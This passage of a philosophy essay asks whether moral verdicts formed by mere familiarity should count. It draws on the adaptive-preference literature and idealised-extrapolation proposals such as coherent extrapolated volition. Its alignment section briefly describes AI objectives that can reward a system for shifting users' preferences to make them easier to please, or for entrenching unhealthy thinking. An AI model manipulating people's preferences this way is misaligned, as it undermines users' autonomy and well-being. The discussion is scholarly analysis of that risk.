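Martin's feelings fade in the same way in the first two rows, but Williams's principle treats the two cases differently because it discounts the effects of power, not habituation as such. It would not apply to the woman who got used to IVF by reading newspapers. In the third row, Martin makes his calm his own by choosing it, but he chooses it because he needs the job, and that is no evidence that the monitoring is fair.

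Much of the disagreement comes from which version of Martin's judgment each test uses. Geuss and the later Christman use his present judgment, while the early Christman uses the judgment he had ten years ago. Brandt uses the judgment Martin would have if he were better informed.

### The habituated judge

The significance of passing the test also depends on what moral truth is. On a constructivist view, passing a good enough test could itself make Martin's verdict correct. On a realist view, passing is only evidence that the verdict is correct, and that evidence is weaker the more often people with bad grounds would also pass.

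Suppose Martin is equally likely to have a good ground for his verdict or nothing but familiarity. Suppose also that, on learning the origin of their verdicts, 90% of people with good grounds keep them, and so do 80% of people who are merely used to something, because it still doesn't bother them. If Martin keeps his verdict, the probability that he has a good ground rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53. If a better test led only 30% of merely habituated people to keep their verdicts, and still 90% of those with good grounds, the probability would rise to 0.75. These numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect something like the 80%, because when Martin asks himself whether it matters that he got used to the software, he consults the same dulled feelings that made him accept it.

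Williams saw a general form of this problem. If people test a belief against everything else they believe, almost any belief will pass. But if the examiner brings in outside standards, the result depends on those standards, and asking the believers adds little. Williams proposes starting from what people believe and taking them through a series of questions. For example, members of a disadvantaged group believe that their society is just. They notice that they believe this only because more powerful people taught them to. They then see that these teachers owe their authority to the system, so the teachers are qualified to vouch for its justice only if it is already just. Finally, they see that the teachers would believe in their own authority whether or not they deserved it.

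Martin can do something similar by applying the debunking argument to himself. He can follow it without feeling outrage, so dulled feelings are less of an obstacle. But he then has to look for another reason to hold the verdict, and his decision to keep it adds no support beyond whatever he finds.

Williams thinks that people who reach the end of his questions should conclude that the system is unjust, not just doubt that it is just. His reason is that those who exercise power over others owe them a justification, and the only one offered has failed. If he is right, Martin should regard the monitoring as unjustified until the firm gives him a proper reason for it, rather than just return to an open mind. This doesn't apply to the woman who accepts IVF, because nobody is exercising power over her that needs her approval.

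One could rely instead on the judgment of someone not yet used to the software, such as a new recruit or the Martin of ten years ago, but either might object merely because it was unfamiliar. The firm could also switch the software off for six months, turn it back on, and ask Martin again. Habituated reactions often recover after a break, so he might well find it oppressive. But it would also be unfamiliar again, and he could not tell from his discomfort alone whether he was responding to the oppression or the unfamiliarity.

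Brandt's method looks more promising because it presents the facts to the person judging, but it does so by repeated exposure. Sometimes this is harmless. If a man fears dogs because one bit him as a child, he can bring to mind hundreds of dogs that never hurt him, and his fear should fade because those dogs are evidence. But suppose Martin spends every evening picturing his manager reading the message to his doctor. His distress is 60 on a scale of 100 on the first evening and falls by a fifth each evening after that, so by the fifth it is about 25. If he objects whenever it is above 30, his acceptance fails Brandt's test if he stops after four evenings and passes if he stops after five, although he learned nothing new on the fifth.

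*Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues more generally that Brandt confuses conditioning with rational deliberation. According to the chapter, he has described the difference between psychologically healthy and unhealthy desires, which is not the difference between rational and irrational ones. A defender could reply that only the facts are meant to change the desire, and that any change due to repetition alone doesn't count. That reply seems right, but it requires separating the effect of the facts from the effect of the repetition within one person, which the debunker was already struggling to do.

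### Stubbornness and suggestibility

Suppose that Martin is now a team leader who trains recruits to use the software. If he took back his verdict, he would have to admit that he had helped to impose something degrading on people who trusted him. His refusal to take it back would then be weak evidence that he has a good ground for it. One could apply Geuss's test to the refusal too, by asking whether he would persist if he recognised this motive. But Martin would be the one answering, and he would still have a reason not to look too closely.

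A person can also give up a good belief for a bad reason. Suppose a confident colleague tells Martin that his teachers drilled a belief in equal pay into him, and that this is the only reason he holds it. Martin has good reasons for the belief, but he is too flustered to recall them and drops it. Merely suggesting abnormality can lower people's confidence in a belief, so some retractions will be like Martin's.

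Christman's later conditions are meant to exclude such cases by requiring that no distorting factor constrain the person's reflection. If being used to the software is a distorting factor, Martin fails the test before he begins to reflect, but otherwise he may pass with his feelings still dulled. The test therefore can't tell us whether habituation corrupts judgment, because we need to know that before we can apply it. A further difficulty, which Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, is that requirements of this kind seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

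### Sour grapes

The political theorist Jon Elster's best-known example comes from a fable in which a hungry fox sees grapes he cannot reach and decides they are sour. *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016) calls such a preference adaptive, because the fox has adjusted what he wants to what he can get. Elster uses the fox against utilitarians who measure a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. They would have to say that the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his lack of desire can hardly justify keeping them from him.

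The fox might well pass an endorsement test. If we told him why he thinks the grapes are sour, he could reply that they are still sour, and nothing will contradict him as long as he can't reach them. Giving him a grape would test his belief. For Martin, the equivalent is an offer of the same work at the same pay without the software. If he accepts at once, he was less content than he said. But he could prefer the other job and still think his employer had done nothing wrong.

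Adaptation and habituation usually go together in Martin's position, but they are different. The fox changes his mind instantly, without repeated exposure, and a person can get used to something he could leave at any time. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, puts both among the irrelevant causes that make a preference less autonomous. His list includes adapting to what is possible, to what other people do and to what one has done in the past. It also includes "the obsession with novelty and the equally unreasonable resistance to novelty", so it counts against Martin's first reaction too if that was only a dislike of something new.

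Elster admits that he cannot define an autonomous preference, except as one that irrelevant causes have not shaped. He also distinguishes autonomy from morality. Someone may acquire an admirable desire merely by conforming to decent neighbours, and as far as Elster can see, someone else might be autonomously spiteful. Martin's attitude could therefore be defective as a preference but correct as a moral verdict.

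### The charge of paternalism

If an attitude can survive a person's own scrutiny and still be defective, someone else will have to point out the defect, and this worries many writers on adaptive preferences. Khader's *Adaptive Preferences* discusses people who perpetuate their own oppression and deprivation or content themselves with it. Development agencies have to decide how far to trust what such people say they want. Khader argues that describing their preferences as failures of autonomy makes us especially likely to discount deprived people's views of their own lives. She would rather define adaptive preferences by their relation to well-being, understood in a way that allows for cultural differences. On this approach, the main question about Martin would be whether the monitoring is bad for him.

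In her book, Khader also rejects the view that autonomy requires people to hold certain values, arguing that it would encourage outsiders to talk people out of the values they have. The review *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* finds this objection oversensitive, since criticism of a culture can be reasonable even when it is painful. But an account based on well-being may also fail to respect people. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum judges preferences against a conception of a good human life, and Terlazzo argues that this shows people only one of the two kinds of respect they are owed.

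The danger of paternalism grows with each condition that a preference has to meet. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* notes that theorists sometimes respond to adaptation by setting stricter requirements for which desires count, and that this adds to the worry that governments will override people's actual desires. Suppose that 80 of Martin's 100 colleagues say they are content. A regulator first discounts the 20 who don't know about the pictures, then another 40 who would once have resisted becoming content. Only 20 of the 80 still count, and the regulator chose the conditions that excluded the other 60.

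A regulator can avoid some of the charge of paternalism by separating the decision not to treat Martin's comfort as evidence that monitoring is acceptable from the decision to forbid him to work under the software. Only the second takes something away from him, so it needs a much better reason. The charge is also weaker where other people are affected. Elster allows that consumers may be left to their own preferences when their choices affect only themselves, but says that in politics other people may object to decisions that rest on defective preferences. Other people are affected here because the firm will use the calm of its older staff to justify monitoring recruits who are not calm about it.

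Elster considers two ways to improve preferences without having an official strike them out. One, which he takes from the political theorist Robert Goodin, is for people to censor themselves, as Martin would if he ignored his own comfort when the staff voted on the software. The other, associated with Jürgen Habermas, is public discussion. People who argue in public cannot recommend a policy just because it suits them, and in time they may come to care about the reasons they have to give. Discussion would put some pressure on habituated verdicts, because "I'm used to it" is no reason to a recruit who isn't. The manager would have to explain why the pictures are necessary, and might discover that ten years of looking at other people's screens had dulled some of the manager's own scruples too.

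Elster, who is broadly sympathetic to the idea, warns that participants in such discussions are disproportionately privileged, and that some want power more than they care about the issue. In Martin's firm, the recruits with the freshest objections would also be the easiest to dismiss. The staff could reduce this problem by collecting objections anonymously and requiring the firm to answer each one with a reason that would make sense to someone on their first day.

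## Should an idealised extrapolation of human values discount habituated verdicts?

Martin and his colleagues can argue only with the knowledge and patience they have. Some philosophers and AI researchers ask what people would value if they were much better informed and had reflected much more, an approach called idealised extrapolation. It has to start from people as they are, including what they have got used to, so anyone who attempts it must decide whether to count verdicts that rest on familiarity.

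### Railton's adviser

Peter Railton gave an influential account of this kind in 1986. On his view, something is good for a person if a fully informed version of that person, who made no mistakes in reasoning, would want the actual person to want it. Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk because it is familiar. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, would want him to want clear fluids.

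Lonnie-Plus overrules the craving because milk would harm Lonnie. It makes no difference to him that the craving comes from familiarity, and if milk were harmless he would presumably let Lonnie enjoy it. So full information corrects the influence of familiarity only where some fact counts against what the person has come to like. The woman who got used to IVF may have no false beliefs about it. A fully informed version of her would know how many embryos the clinics discard, and might be just as calm. She would also know that her calm came from habituation, but she might dismiss that, as people can in Brandt's test and the other endorsement tests.

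Railton's adviser settles only what is good for one person. For moral rightness, Railton asked what would be rational if the interests of everyone affected counted equally. This test works well in the case of Sophia Auld, whose comfort with slavery would have weighed very little against Frederick Douglass's interest in being free. It helps less with IVF, because people disagree about whether an embryo has any interests.

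### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) extends the idea to humanity as a whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, was considering what goal to give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. He thought programmers who wrote a list of moral principles would get some of them wrong, so he proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions and use the answer to decide what should replace the initial design. He described the proposal as provisional. Some of the eight clauses in its definition would weaken habituated verdicts, while others would produce new ones.

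Yudkowsky's extrapolation uses the wishes people would have if they "knew more". For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so he would ask for B if he knew more. This condition favours discounting habituated verdicts, because people would learn any facts that familiarity had kept them from looking into, as well as how they came to hold their verdicts. If they also "thought faster", which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better, they could check those verdicts against the rest of what they believe.

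The clause "were more the people we wished we were" comes closest to a debunking argument. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred but makes up the reason that Steve hurts people. Fred sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as something Fred really wants, since Fred would be horrified by it if he hated Steve less. By the same reasoning, an extrapolation should discount a person's acceptance of IVF if she wishes that familiarity did not affect her moral judgment. But if another person is proud of having overcome her squeamishness, the clause would preserve her acceptance.

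Yudkowsky's phrase "had grown up farther together" allows new habituation into the extrapolation. He does not want to predict what each person would become alone in a padded cell, because people influence one another and some of that influence makes them kinder. In an answer to a reader, he describes giving a person new knowledge, letting her think for a year, and seeing what her opinion would be "after growing up for fifty years". That is longer than most people have had to get used to IVF. If the imagined society took up a practice in its first decade, its members might accept it by the fifth only because they had become used to it. Yudkowsky allows the extrapolation to leave out social influences that people would judge not worth including, such as trashy television. Habituation could also be left out, but only if people would judge it not worth including.

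Two further clauses concern agreement. The AI should act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and leave options open where it can't predict what people would decide. This would screen out a verdict that depended on which practices people happened to meet first, but not acceptance of a practice that everybody was bound to get used to, because people would accept it in every version of the future. The AI should also act where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere", and Yudkowsky counts the strength of wishes as well as the number of people who hold them. A strong, clear preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%. This could count against habituated acceptance, because people who are used to a practice often merely don't mind it, while the remaining objectors may mind a great deal. He also wanted the AI to be slower to act on a distant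 future self's "yes" than on its "no". Later in the same essay, though, he demotes these weightings to optional additions.

The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" most directly supports discounting. Under it, the AI considers only the desires and parts of a person's character that she would want considered, so it leaves out verdicts that came only from familiarity if people would want them left out. The final clause, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", lets the process rewrite itself, so people could add or remove such a discount later.

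Yudkowsky clearly did not want familiarity to settle whether a practice is acceptable. He hoped an extrapolation would reveal which of our practices is a crime that seems to us "a normal and harmless institution", as slavery once did. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. But he was equally wary of first reactions. When someone suggested that the programmers look at the predicted future before letting the AI create it, he asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

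Separating new knowledge from new habits may be harder than the list of clauses suggests. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about his next hunt and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who cares about an abstract question in mathematics. To come to care about that question, the hunter-gatherer would need years of schooling among people who already cared about mathematics. He would learn a great deal from them and also get used to how they live.

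### Why idealise at all?

Railton and Yudkowsky both give a person's idealised attitudes more authority than her actual ones. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks what justifies this. The natural answer is that better conditions make us more accurate, just as charging a watch's weak battery makes the watch a better guide to the time. This answer assumes that the truth about value is independent of our attitudes, as the time is independent of the watch. But many people who favour idealisation believe that there is no such independent truth and that things are valuable because of our attitudes to them, so they can't justify idealisation this way.

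The reliability premise rests on the same assumption that the watch owner makes, so someone who thinks that attitudes determine what is acceptable needs another reason to discount the attitudes that familiarity produced.

*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) replies that if a person's actual attitudes could never be wrong, she would have nothing to learn by reflecting. This is a good reason to distinguish her values from her actual attitudes. But many idealisations would do that, including one that corrected her factual mistakes without changing her habits.

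A better reply starts from what people's attitudes are about. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She is attracted to the marriage she imagines, so even a philosopher who thinks that her desires determine her good can ask how she would feel about the real one. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Even if this reply works, it supports only the clause "knew more", because it relies on the woman being mistaken about the marriage she wants, and a woman who has got used to IVF may understand it perfectly well.

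One can also compare value with colour. Even if a tomato is red only because of how it looks to us, we don't decide its colour by looking at it under a green lamp. We already treat some conditions as bad for judging colour. We do something similar in morality, where "you're only saying that because you're used to it" is a recognisable criticism. This seems the best reason for someone who doesn't believe in independent moral truth to discount habituated verdicts, though, like the constructivist's argument, it works only on people who accept the criticism.

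### What idealisation leaves to choice

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, sympathises with idealisation but argues that a person cannot use it to settle all her choices. She could idealise herself in many ways, and she needs some basis for choosing among them. Full information is not enough, because a person who knew everything would still have to decide which of two conflicting values should give way. She could rely on her present attitudes, but she may be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else, and she could be mistaken about it too. Relying on her idealised attitudes would be circular. Many bad procedures would also produce people who approve of them. For example, someone whom a skilled brainwasher had made to love paperclips might well be grateful for the change.

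Yudkowsky noticed part of this difficulty, which is that we can't find out what wisdom is by asking how a person would define it if she were wiser. He suggests first asking how she would define it if she knew more and thought faster, and then using her answer to ask again. This gets the process started, but its result may depend on its starting point.

Carlsmith also considers a test on which an influence may be suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. This test would count against habituation, because familiarity reconciles people to public hangings as well as to trains. But it would also count against people's love for their home towns. Somebody who had grown up in another town would have loved that one instead, and hardly anyone would want an extrapolation to take that love away.

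A man who loves his home town need not think that it is better than other towns or that outsiders should love it too, but a woman who accepts IVF is committed to thinking that other people do nothing wrong by using it. So she might reasonably want an extrapolation to keep the attachments that familiarity gave her and discount the moral verdicts. On Carlsmith's view, she would then be choosing how to idealise herself, because no prior fact about her idealised self obliges her to draw the line there. Carlsmith recommends treating idealised selves as advisers, whom a person can decide to trust more or less. Whoever designs an extrapolation for everyone also makes this choice, even if they never think about familiarity, because they have then in effect decided to let it count.

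### Four rules

A designer could deal with familiarity in at least four ways. The simplest is to use people's present verdicts, which respects what they now think but would have preserved slavery in a society used to it.

Using people's verdicts from their first encounter with a practice avoids habituation altogether. But it also discards everything they have learned since, and it keeps their aversion to novelty, which is no better a guide than familiarity. Some people have no such verdict to use, like the granddaughter who grew up with IVF and never encountered it as something new.

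The debunking argument suggests keeping what people have learned and removing only the effect of familiarity. To apply this rule, a designer has to know how large that effect is.

Finally, the designer could extrapolate the values of people as they were before the technology arrived and as they are now. The designer would imagine giving both groups the same facts and plenty of time to think, and would act only on the verdicts that both reach.

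Suppose that 30% of people accept a new practice when they first meet it and 80% accept it twenty years later. Suppose also that 30 points of the rise came from facts they learned and 20 from familiarity, and that the two effects add up. Without familiarity, acceptance would be 60%.

Now suppose that 15 of those 20 points only cancelled novelty aversion. These people first rejected the practice because it was strange, and stopped once it was familiar. Familiarity removed a bias in them rather than numbing them, so discounting their acceptance would bring the bias back. Only the other 5 points come from people whom familiarity numbed, so the right figure is 75%. People who were neither put off by strangeness nor numbed by exposure would reach the same figure, because they would start at 45% and the facts would bring them to 75%.

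| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Use present verdicts | 80% accept |
| Use verdicts at first encounter | 30% accept |
| Remove familiarity, treating the first encounter as neutral | 60% accept |
| Remove familiarity and novelty aversion | 75% accept |
| Keep only what converges | 60% accept, 20% reject, 20% unsettled |

If the practice needed the support of two thirds of the people, it would pass with 75% and fail with 60%. The history and the facts people learned are the same in both cases, so the result depends on which state counts as neutral. It seems better to remove both habituation and novelty aversion, since the case against the first also applies to the second. But nobody has ever encountered a new technology free of both biases, so a designer would have to estimate how people would judge without them. The experiments on repetition are not much help, because they do not establish whether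 the first rating or the later one is distorted.

The last row assumes that familiarity only ever turned rejection into acceptance, and that the facts persuade the same people from either starting point. Then 60% accept the practice both ways, 20% reject it both ways, and for the other 20% the answer depends on where they start. An advantage is that the designer doesn't need to know how many of that 20% were merely getting over the strangeness. But a practice has to be either legal or illegal while the question is unsettled, and leaving the law unchanged favours whichever it already is. Convergence also fails to detect any bias that people had at both times, such as the familiarity with slavery that most Romans had before and after the invention of concrete.

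The assumption that the effects add up is convenient but doubtful. The woman described earlier found IVF so repellent that she would not listen to a defence of it until familiarity had calmed her down. If many people are like her, the facts persuade more people once they are used to the practice. Suppose acceptance started at 30%, and the facts alone would have raised it by 20 points and familiarity alone by 10, but the two together raised it by 50. Removing the effect of familiarity could then mean asking what the facts would have done alone, which gives 50% acceptance, or subtracting what familiarity would have done alone, which gives 70%. Splitting the extra 20 points equally attributes 30 points to the facts and 20 to familiarity, as in the first example, and so hides the disagreement between the two methods.

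In the woman's case, 70% seems more accurate. Familiarity made people willing to listen, and they then heard a reason. If they listened only because they wanted an excuse for what they already felt, 50% would be fairer.

A 20-point effect is also much larger than the evidence supports. Repetition in the experiments would move about 3 people in 100 from condemning an act to accepting it. Removing a familiarity effect of that size would lower acceptance only from 80% to 77%, so the choice would rarely matter. Going back to first encounters would still lower acceptance drastically, mostly by discarding what people had learned.

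### Options nobody has met

A designer can at least look up what people said about IVF in 1978, but a superintelligence might create options nobody has encountered. Suppose it creates a device that lets two people feel each other's emotions all day. To extrapolate what people would think of the device if they knew more, an AI would have to account for what it is like to live with, and a written description may not convey that. So the AI simulates a woman who uses the device for a year. By the end she knows whether it has brought her closer to her husband or worn her out, but she has also got used to having no private feelings.

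Sobel mentions someone who would love the taste of pineapple if he tried it. He would find this out with one bite. If he disliked the first ten bites and enjoyed the eleventh, we might wonder whether he had discovered something about pineapple or just acquired a taste for it. The difference hardly matters for his own enjoyment, but it does matter for a moral verdict. If the woman with the device comes to think that nobody needs emotional privacy, she may have learned that privacy is overrated, or she may have lost her sense of what she gave up.

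Carlsmith gives two similar cases, a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists, and a machine so blissful that its users come to regard time in it as the highest good. People see these experiences as brainwashing and addiction beforehand, but as insight afterwards. Asking people who have had the experience, or people who haven't, therefore doesn't settle whether a person's idealised self should read the novel or enter the machine.

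The AI might limit the woman's exposure to the device. Suppose she learns nearly everything she can learn from the device in four weeks, and her unease fades by 5% a week. After four weeks she still has about 81% of it, and after a year about 7%. Stopping at four weeks would give her most of the information with little habituation. But some of the device's most important effects, such as its long-term effect on a marriage, would take twenty years to appear. She could read other couples' accounts of these effects, but those couples would be thoroughly used to the device.

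Simulation would also allow a test that nobody can run on real societies. The AI could simulate both the actual device and one that slowly harms its users' children, and see whether people get used to each. Suppose 85% come to accept the harmless device and 80% the harmful one. Someone who began with a probability of 0.5 that a device was harmless should raise it only to about 0.52 on learning that a person had come to accept it. If only 20% came to accept the harmful one, the probability would rise to about 0.81. These acceptance rates would be direct evidence for or against the reliability premise, at least where the wrong consists in harm. The test would not work for the objection that emotional privacy matters in itself, because the AI can't simulate a world that differs only in that privacy doesn't matter.

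Yudkowsky considered the possibility that a sufficiently detailed model of a person would itself be a person, in which case testing the harmful device in these simulations would harm real people. He thought the AI might have to use only simulations that feel nothing, and he worried that this would make its predictions less accurate or bias them. An AI could perhaps predict how people get used to things without putting anyone through it, but it would have very little to base the prediction on if nobody had ever had the experience.

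### Alignment research on changing preferences

Existing AI systems learn about human values from cruder evidence, mainly choices and ratings. Researchers on alignment, the problem of making AI act as people want, have usually treated those values as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied what happens when they change. In their example, Alice tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to forget that and order her fast food. The assistant cannot satisfy both her earlier and her later preferences.

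They represent a person's preferences at each moment as a separate way of scoring events, and allow the AI's actions to change which one the person has. They then compare eight objectives for the AI, several of which resemble the four rules. Scoring events by the preferences a person has at the time, or by those she ends up with, is like using present verdicts. Both can reward a system for making people easier to please. Scoring events by her initial preferences is like using the first encounter, and can lock her into those preferences. A therapy chatbot that kept following what a patient wanted on the first day might encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that he would otherwise have come to question.

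Another objective uses the preferences people would have had without the AI. This removes the AI's influence but leaves the habituation that would have happened anyway. The objective that corresponds to convergence lets the AI act only if every set of preferences a person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This is very cautious. For example, Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would always want to see them, so the AI might do nothing. Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as picking out one privileged set of preferences, which works well if somebody picks the right set.

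They conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. They also point out that the same mathematical model can describe influence that seems sinister or welcome, depending on the story told about it. We therefore cannot use the mathematics to identify a neutral state, just as we could not use the percentages in the invented example.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much moral preferences change by repeatedly asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people, who completed three to five sessions of 60 pairs each over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. AI models trained on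 an individual's answers predicted them less well if that person was inconsistent. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and they recommend also collecting people's reasons. The study did not test habituation, but the same difficulty makes the polls on IVF hard to interpret. A model that learned only from poll answers could not distinguish someone who had been reassured about the children from someone who had just got used to the clinics.

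Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want. They propose that a system should improve people's well-being subject to five constraints. It should not set a person's immediate wants against her deeper values, shift her preferences too far, or increase her factual errors. It should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants, and she should be able to endorse the outcome afterwards.

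Most of these constraints would let habituation through. Martin's years with the monitoring software ended a conflict between his unease and his need for the job, so by the first standard they did him good. He now endorses the outcome, and he need not have acquired a single false belief. The limit on shifting preferences is the likeliest to catch him. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance *d* between the preferences a person can be expected to have at time *t* under the system's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀:

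Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

where θₜ stands for the person's preferences and E for an expected value. This distance must stay below a ceiling at every step, and its sum over time must stay within a budget.

Whether a system complies then depends on the baseline. Suppose an AI system introduces the practice from the invented example, and the limit is 25 percentage points of acceptance. If people in the baseline neither learn of the practice's benefits nor live with it, acceptance there stays at 30%, the distance is 50 points, and the system has exceeded the limit. If they learn of the benefits but don't live with the practice, the distance is 20 points and the system complies. If the practice would have spread anyway, the distance is zero. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing a baseline is partly a moral decision. They suggest minimal intervention as the baseline for some purposes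 and a human tutor for education, and they warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction.

Other researchers worry more that AI will fall behind changing norms. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems closely aligned with people's past preferences will suit those people less and less over time. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests asking the affected populations again from time to time, for example through a vote, and updating the models to match. This would prevent an AI from enforcing the opinions of 1978 for ever. But the AI would adopt people's current verdicts at each update, whether learning or habituation had changed them.

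Repeated surveys would be more useful if they started before a technology arrived and asked people for their reasons each time. First reactions can't be collected once everyone has got used to the technology. With a record of those reactions, researchers could check each early objection against what has happened since.
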